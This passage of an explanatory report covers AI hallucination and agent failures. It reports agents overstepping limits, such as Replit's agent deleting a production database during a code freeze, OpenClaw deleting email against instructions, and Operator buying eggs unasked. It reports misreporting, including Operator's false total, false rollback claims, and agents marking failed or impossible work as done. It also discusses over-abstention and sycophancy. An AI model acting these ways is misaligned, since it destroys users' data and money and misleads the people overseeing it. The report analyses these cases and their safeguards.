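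The proofs also don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The first one constructs a set of correct answers specifically to make each model fail, whereas a real fact, such as the date of a dentist appointment, doesn't depend on which model is answering. But Kalai and colleagues' error-free program wouldn't be a useful assistant either, since it would answer "I don't know" to nearly every request.

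### Pleasing people and declining to answer

Changing the tests would not remove every incentive to make things up. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) list training on human preferences as a separate cause. People judge a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the replies those people like. People tend to like replies that agree with them. Müller and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others, which found that five assistants tended to flatter or agree with users. Such an assistant may agree with a user who insists that a meeting is on Tuesday, even though the calendar shows Wednesday.

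Kalai and colleagues point out that preference training has also reduced some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Its effect on guessing probably depends on what the judges reward. If they prefer a confident answer over "I don't know" without checking whether the answer is correct, they encourage guessing, as does a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

Users may also prefer answers to abstentions, and an assistant that abstains too often is of little use. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, showed the same breadth of knowledge, with 38.8% of their responses matching the facts. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. The paper recommends that a model that declines at least explain where to find reliable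 information.

Models that abstain more don't necessarily decline the right questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist, and those that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain on real ones. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Someone who doubts a term should therefore first ask whether it is real.

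Neither test measured whether users would put up with so many refusals. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on wrong answers that sounded confident, and changed how much they relied on a model when it expressed doubt. This suggests that expressing uncertainty can help people, but it doesn't show that they will choose an assistant that does so. For everyday chores, an assistant can often ask a question instead of refusing. Answering "Which Bob do you mean?" takes a few seconds and may prevent an email to the wrong person.

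### How often models warn the user

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask clarifying questions and whether the models' wording reveals when they are guessing. They gave five open models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

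The models responded to incomplete questions with a request for the missing detail or a refusal to answer in 33.7% of cases. In the rest they gave an answer, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing information or the model's assumption about it. The error rate among answers rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones.

Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, meaning a phrase such as "I think" or "might". The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to make hedging a very useful sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

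Sadi and colleagues summarize this with a measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more hesitantly than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Hedging scored 0.56. In about two thirds of such pairs, neither answer contains a hedge, so a reader can't use hedging to tell which is wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence ratings in the Princeton study were about as uninformative.

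The results may not apply to the best commercial assistants, because the study tested none of them. It also used the lowest reasoning settings and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models were not given. Without those questions, the error rates were 34.1% and 48.8%, so a missing detail still had an effect.

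The study also had the grading problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. Its two human raters marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The raters agreed closely, so the usual consistency check did not reveal the mistake. The researchers later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best commercial models have improved quickly on AA-Omniscience, which asks 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and business. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A late-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis has revised the test since its launch, so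 the 2025 and 2026 scores may not be exactly comparable.

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4.2% in early November, as Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. This was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Combined with its index of 54, the rate implies that the model answered between 55% and 60% of the questions correctly and only 2% to 4% wrongly, depending on whether the rate covers all questions or only those it did not answer correctly. On the remaining two fifths or so, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

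Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Fable is more accurate than Gemini but scores lower when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score about 2 and Gemini between 45 and 50. Someone who can easily check the answers may still prefer Fable, because it answers more questions correctly.

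A low hallucination rate means little unless the model's accuracy is shown with it. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer almost every question.

AA-Omniscience measures what models can recall, but an assistant that can search the web or read the user's files does not have to rely on memory. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's input. Müller and colleagues conclude from earlier research that it reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. A model can misread a document or cite one that does not support its answer. Users may trust the answer more because it has a citation, even if they never open the source.

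Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards an invented answer over "I don't know" when a search finds nothing useful. A model also has to use the search tool. When the researchers asked three assistants in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three invented a meaning. Each either hadn't searched the web or couldn't.

For most chores, the facts are in the user's own messages and calendar, so their rarity in the training text matters little. An assistant can read the rent in a letter from the landlord instead of guessing it, though it can still misreport the amount.

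## Air Canada's invented refund rule, and experiments on trust after errors

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt spent money because a chatbot on Air Canada's website described a refund that the airline did not offer. He took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, and won. The case is the best-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's false statement. Experiments suggest that whether people keep trusting an assistant after it makes an error depends mostly on whether they notice the error.

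### The bereavement fare

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after the trip.

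Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day to ask how large the discount would be, and an employee said the fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in Canadian dollars). The evidence doesn't show whether the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, the day before the return flight.

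Moffatt and Air Canada then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct policy and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund.

The chatbot may not have used a language model, although people often cite the case as an example of hallucination. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written a wrong sentence into a scripted reply.

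### Why the airline had to pay

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. The main dispute was over whether the airline was responsible for the statement and whether Moffatt's reliance on it was reasonable.

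Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to the airline. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

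Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This is persuasive because, if a correct page elsewhere were enough of a defense, customers would have to read that page every time, and asking the chatbot would save them no work.

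Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore did not decide whether such terms could have protected the airline, and another company that submits its contract as evidence might do better.

Rivers took $380 as the price of each bereavement fare, added taxes and charges, and subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid, which gave $650.88 in damages. Air Canada also had to pay $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. Rivers made two addition errors of $10 each, so the damages should have been $670.88 by the decision's own figures.

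The decision does not bind other courts. Business Law Today points out that it is "not a court decision", and Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, so neither side argued the law in much depth. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development, because earlier law had dealt with automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. The ruling came 15 months after Moffatt first asked for the refund, and many people would have given up on $650 well before then.

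### When somebody else's assistant is wrong

Companies have continued to use support chatbots that invent rules. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a program for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One customer emailed support to ask why, and an AI agent signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. The company had no such policy. Some customers announced that they were canceling before Michael Truell, one of the founders, apologized and refunded the customer who had written in. The company accepted responsibility without a lawsuit, probably because losing subscribers could have cost it far more than one refund.

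The result was different when the false statement came from a general-purpose assistant and concerned someone outside the conversation. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and the journalist had quickly established that the accusation was false.

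The two rulings do not conflict, because defamation and negligent misrepresentation have different requirements. Warnings and checking helped OpenAI, whereas Air Canada had given Moffatt no reason to doubt its chatbot. Neither ruling covers a traveler who asks a general assistant about an airline's refund rules and gets a wrong answer, which may now be the more common case. The airline did not make that statement, and the assistant's provider will point to its warnings, so the traveler may well have to bear the loss.

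### Errors that people notice

Before chatbots were common, psychologists had found that people quickly abandon a computer program after seeing it fail. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion, and found that people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

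A newer study suggests that wrong shopping advice has a similar effect. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study, which was led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and published in a journal in August 2026. The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who had encountered wrong AI output while shopping online. They then gave 590 people from the same countries a short scenario in which an assistant recommended a product, using either accurate or invented information. People who read the false recommendation rated how far the assistant had violated their expectations at 4.48 on average, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate one.

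In Abbas and colleagues' model, people who felt more let down reported more skepticism and checking, thought the assistant less competent, and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to use the assistant again or buy the product, and more likely to speak badly of it. Once the model included the change in trust, seeing the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

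The evidence is strongest for the first step in this chain, because the researchers randomly assigned which recommendation each participant read. They only measured the later steps, so someone who already disliked AI might have scored high on all of them. The participants were volunteers recruited online who said what they would do in an imagined shop, whereas real customers may complain but still come back.

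Some participants saw a notice explaining how the system worked, but it did not significantly reduce their sense that the assistant had failed. In the interviews, consumers generally said they would rather see changes that prevent another false answer than receive an apology. Air Canada promised such a change when it said it would update its chatbot, but this did not help the customer who had already bought the tickets.

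### Errors that people miss

In the shopping study, the large difference between the two scores shows that readers recognized the bad advice. People are less likely to recognize bad advice when they ask about something they do not know. Moffatt asked about Air Canada's refund policy because it was unfamiliar, and believed the reply.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who study media effects, tested whether a conversational style makes people more likely to believe a chatbot's false statements. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Many people assume that machines lack human intuition, and a conversational style weakened that belief. Sundar adds that an answer to a user's exact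 question seems tailor-made. Tools for checking the information made users more skeptical.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) examines labels that state how confident a model is or which sources it used, through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The labels changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People disagreed about what an AI's "confidence" meant. They considered sources crucial, but worried about how reliable the sources were and how much work it would take to check them. They were skeptical of medical answers whatever the label.

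Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed earlier studies, and Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, summarizes their review. They separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting other sources) and reliance (using the answer in a decision), which they argue researchers often confuse. Separating the three makes the results above easier to compare. The review contains no new experiment, so it has no effect size to compare with the shopping study's.

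Trusting an answer, acting on it and checking it can each occur without the others. Someone may doubt an answer but use it anyway because checking would take too long. People may also check the wrong detail. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the chat, but the call was about the size of the discount rather than the deadline. Many experiments collect ratings of trust, which do not show whether a person would have opened the source or bought the ticket.

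### Why trust can be both too low and too high

The experiments seem to disagree. People lose confidence in a program after seeing it fail, yet a conversational style makes them trust a chatbot more even when it is badly wrong. Both results make sense if trust depends on the errors people notice. Suppose an assistant gets a share e of its answers wrong, and the user notices a share n of those errors. The assistant then appears to be wrong at a rate of

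e × n.

Suppose two assistants each give 100 answers. The first makes 5 errors, all of them obvious, such as failing to turn on a light, so it appears to be 95% accurate. The second makes 20 errors in fluent prose, and the user notices only 2, so it appears to be 98% accurate. The user will trust the second assistant more, although it is wrong four times as often. If the user later learns of all 20 errors, its apparent accuracy drops to 80%, and algorithm aversion may push the user's trust lower still.

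An assistant's developers can therefore raise trust either by reducing its errors or by making them harder to notice, and a satisfaction rating does not distinguish between the two. A conversational style, which raised trust in Liao and Sundar's study even when the information was false, could make errors harder to notice. Interviews have the same limitation. Most of the Claude users who told Anthropic that unreliability got in the way of good decisions had caught it themselves, and users who had missed the errors would have had nothing to report.

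In Augenstein's experiment, learning the truth had a larger effect than any label, which suggests that users should see some answers checked. They can check a few at random rather than those that look odd, since they would notice the odd errors anyway. Ten thorough checks would uncover at least one error 89% of the time with the second assistant in the example, compared with 40% for the first. Ten checks are too few to measure either error rate, but they would usually stop someone from thinking that the second assistant was nearly perfect.

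For many chores, though, the truth arrives too late to help. Moffatt learned that the rule was wrong only after buying both tickets.

### Assistants' answers about the news

The largest test of what ordinary readers might be missing is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU and the BBC organized 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, drawn from ones audiences had asked. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

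Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a slant absent from the source). According to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

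| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would fall to about 34%. In one answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France program as fact, altered the quotation and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. Radiodays Europe reported that when Radio France's testers asked who the pope was, an assistant answered that it was Francis, who had died weeks earlier.

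The 45% covers answers with a significant issue, which could include answers with correct facts but no source, so the 20% for accuracy is the better figure for readers who mainly want to know whether to believe an answer. The request to use a particular broadcaster's material, which few users make, may also have caused some of the sourcing errors. The raters worked for publishers, who are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles. Hiding the assistants' names kept the raters from favoring one of the four, but they could still have been strict with all of them.

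The assistants had the most trouble with fast-changing stories. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Even so, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. This fits OpenAI's explanation that models learn to guess because tests reward guessing.

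That earlier study, published in February 2025, covered 100 questions. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers. In the second round, the figure for the BBC's own set of answers was 37%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Thirty questions to four assistants yield at most 120 answers, so the 37% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The BBC also used seven criteria in the first round and five in the second.

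The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The nearest thing to an update is a smaller test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says the test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked such claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

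This is encouraging, but a chatbot that rejects a known piece of propaganda can still cite the wrong article for a true claim. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) summarizes other audits in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgment. The 2025 error rates are probably higher than those of today's assistants, but nobody has published a comparable newer figure.

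In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up three points in a year (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). Few of them are likely to catch a sourcing error, because that requires opening the source, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026). Separate BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

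When readers do learn of an error, they place some of the blame on the news organization named in the answer. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK. In the survey, 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% wanted the government or regulators to set the rules, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content that bears their name, even if an AI summary introduced the mistake. The BBC also found that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if a summary contained errors. A broadcaster doesn't control Gemini or ChatGPT, so it can't correct them the way Air Canada could correct its own chatbot.

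## The Replit database deletion and other agents that broke instructions

An agent can act on its own mistakes, sometimes after the user has told it not to, whereas a false answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Off-task behavior means doing something the user did not ask for or had forbidden, including falsely reporting that work is done. In the best-known case, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes.

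### Nine days on Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He was trying out Replit, a service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. According to The Stack, the agent used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about the project on X, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes many of the posts. At first he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, but he later complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and giving false reports about a software test.

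On July 18, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during a freeze. This was the production database, which held the app's live data. Developers normally experiment on a separate development database, but Replit used one database for both at the time, and Lemkin had not realized this. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

The agent then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried one anyway, and on July 19 he posted that it had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", but his own post is more direct evidence. Replit's quick-start guide had already described rollbacks of database changes.

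Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which he called "unacceptable". Lemkin was to receive compensation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

The exact instruction is less certain, because Lemkin did not publish his full prompts. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. In The Register's report, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings when discussing a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about invented data. But Masad did not dispute that there was a freeze, and he acknowledged users' complaints that the agent ignored freezes. On July 20 Lemkin posted that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

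### The agent's confession

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, ignored his instructions and caused "a catastrophic failure". SaaStr's account presents the agent's claim of panic as the cause and adds that the agent tried to conceal the deletion.

A command log can show that a deletion took place. The agent's explanation is a different kind of evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards, continuing a conversation that by then included an angry user's accusation. The explanation need not match whatever produced the command. A person in that position might write "I panicked", and the training text contains many such apologies. The same applies to the apology email that, according to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote at Lemkin's request.

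There is also no good evidence that the agent lied about the rollback, since lying requires knowing the truth. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would be enough to explain an ordinary hallucination. Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

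### Eggs and email

A few months earlier, Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, for The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and logged it in to grocery services, which gave it access to saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from the computer. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

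OpenAI required Operator to ask before any purchase, but relied on the model to follow this rule. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces the hidden instructions, which tell the model to get final confirmation before completing any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published at launch, describes a test on 607 tasks in which the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it was needed. At that rate, an agent that takes one such action a day would skip about 29 confirmations a year. The egg purchase was therefore a known kind of failure, though OpenAI said it was still examining the cause.

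Most skipped confirmations do no harm, because the action is what the user wanted. OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or potentially severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The company estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, which would leave roughly one serious error in 200 tasks.

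The third case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot, in which she asks the agent at 6:00 what it is doing and by 6:03 writes "STOP OPENCLAW", while it keeps issuing commands. One command, labelled a "nuclear option", was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

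Yue's posts are the main evidence for what happened in this case and why. She wrote that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the session, and this removed her instruction. When asked later whether it remembered the instruction, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). If Yue's diagnosis is right, the agent was probably just agreeing with a question that restated the rule, and its confession is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's.

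Three incidents can't show how common this is. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, since it depends on how often agents have the opportunity to exceed their authority.

### Why an instruction may not hold

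A model receives the developer's rules, the user's messages, the results of its tools and its own earlier output as one long text. Developers train it to give extra weight to instructions, which makes obedience more likely but does not make any action impossible. An error message or a long run of similar commands also affects what the model writes next. Repeating a rule in capitals may improve the odds, but the rule is still text competing with other text. (Text planted by an outsider can compete in the same way.)

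A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary keeps "clean up the inbox" but drops "wait for my approval", the agent is left with a request the user never made. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there did not reveal this risk. A long session may be compacted several times, and every summary has to keep the rule.

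Training may also make agents more inclined to finish a task than to stop, because developers often reward them for completing tasks. If admitting failure earns no credit, as on SWE-bench, training makes stopping less likely. It is hard to prove that this caused any one incident, but studies have found agents claiming to have finished tasks they hadn't, as such training would lead us to expect.

### Work reported as done

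In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench test. Mehta compared how often an agent submitted a repair with how often the repair passed the project's tests.

| Model | Runs with a submitted repair | Runs with a working repair | Bugs with five submitted repairs, none working |
|---|---|---|---|
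| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Mehta calls the outcome in the last column "silent semantic failure". The agent doesn't crash or return an empty answer, so someone who only checks that it finished will see nothing wrong. These cases account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. Rerunning the agent and comparing results would not help much either, because the five wrong repairs resembled each other far more than repairs for unrelated bugs did. The agent seems to have misread the bug in much the same way each time.

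Instructions hardly changed GPT-5's success rate. When Mehta told it to state its understanding of the bug before editing anything, the rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it was told to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%.

In a second experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. Only GPT-5 declined with any frequency, doing so in 40% of its runs.

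This is good evidence of a bias towards acting, with some reservations. The bug report was misleading, and a human programmer might also look for something to fix. Submitting a repair isn't quite a claim that it works. Every model failed to fix eight of the bugs in every run, and the tests for some of those may be faulty, as they were for the airline tasks in the Princeton study. Three of the four models date from 2025.

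Newer models are better at noticing that a task cannot be done, but some still report it as done. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable. The researchers had made the other physically impossible by changing one value or assumption, and two independent methods confirmed that it was impossible. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

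Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model solved a corrected problem and gave the status "solved". One problem described a beam resting on ground that can push it up but cannot hold it down. By the laws of mechanics, its left end had to lift by 3.49 mm, but the problem stated that a gauge showed it 2.84 mm lower. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest, calculated the answer without it and reported success. Five of the 11 replies mentioned such a change only in prose, so software that reads only the structured part of a reply would miss it.

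The two labels partly explain the failure, because neither fits a reply that solves a slightly different problem. Yang and Wang retested four models with the label "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. The models may also miss the flaw. On 20 simpler pairs, the same three Claude models accepted 23 flawed problems and mentioned the flaw in only 11 of those replies. AI raters sorted the replies, and no human validated their ratings. The failure is avoidable, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems in the main set.

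A restaurant booking can go wrong in the same way. If a user asks for a table at 7:00 and only 7:45 is free, an assistant might book 7:45, mention the change in the middle of a long message and mark the job as done. According to the blogger thezvi, Operator would instead ask the user what to do.

### Permissions and separate systems

The software around a model can block an action regardless of what the model writes. All three agents had permissions they didn't need for their tasks. Suggesting which emails to delete requires only the ability to read them, comparing egg prices doesn't require a credit card, and an agent under a freeze shouldn't be able to write to a database. Read-only access would have prevented the damage in each case, even if nobody knew why the model misbehaved.

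Restricting an agent's access makes it less convenient to use. With read-only access, Yue would have had to delete the mail herself or grant a second permission once she had approved the list. Many services also don't let users limit access precisely enough. A grocery login includes the saved card, so the only safe choice may be to remove the card and type in its number for every order. Someone who wants an agent to finish a job unattended also has to give it all the access the job requires.

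Replit chose to separate the development and production databases. Replit says its agent now works on the development database and cannot modify the production one, although for most apps it can read a copy of the production data. When the owner publishes a new version, the software flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The owner pays for the production database's storage and computing time, and the app may go offline briefly during publishing. Even with the approval step, an owner who renames a table and doesn't confirm the renaming when asked loses the data in it.

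The separation also doesn't enforce a code freeze, as SaaStr points out, and it depends on the agent working in the right database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026. Personal chores often have no test system. Someone can set up a practice inbox, as Yue did, but it may leave out whatever causes trouble in the real one.

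### Confirmation and undo

Operator's confirmations failed because they relied on the model deciding to ask. In a stricter design, the software intercepts a tool call such as "place order" and holds it until the user presses a button. This step remains even if the model loses an instruction. The confirmation prompt should show the command and the shop's total, since the model's summary may be wrong, as Operator's figure of $19.68 was.

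Confirmations take time, though. If an agent asks for 50 approvals a day and each takes ten seconds to read, the user spends more than eight minutes on them. Nearly all the requests will be fine, so many people will probably start approving them without reading. A user who reads only one prompt in five will let through about four in five mistakes while still feeling in control. Asking less often helps. Operator's instructions required it to ask only before the final step, not before adding an item to a cart. But when one prompt covers 200 deletions, the user can easily approve them all without checking each one.

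OpenAI also used software to enforce supervision. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user left the page. This gave the user a chance to step in, but many chores are hardly worth delegating if the user has to watch.

Stopping an agent after it has started is less dependable. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If so, her longer messages may have gone to the model as ordinary text. Even a stop command that always works can come too late. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the coding program Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026.

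Undo doesn't require anyone to react in time. Replit automatically saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of an app's code, files, conversation and connected databases. Checkpoints take up storage, and returning to one discards any good work done since. Backups also have to be complete, and in the 2026 case that Antipov describes, they restored only part of the data. Users need to know that they can undo changes. Lemkin nearly gave up on his data because the agent wrongly told him it couldn't be recovered.

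Some actions cannot be undone. Fowler could not reverse the egg delivery, and an email to the wrong person stays in that person's inbox. Software can sometimes delay such actions to give people time to cancel them. For example, it can hold each outgoing email for ten minutes, but then every correct email also arrives ten minutes late.

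## Stored ChatGPT conversations: training, court orders and public links

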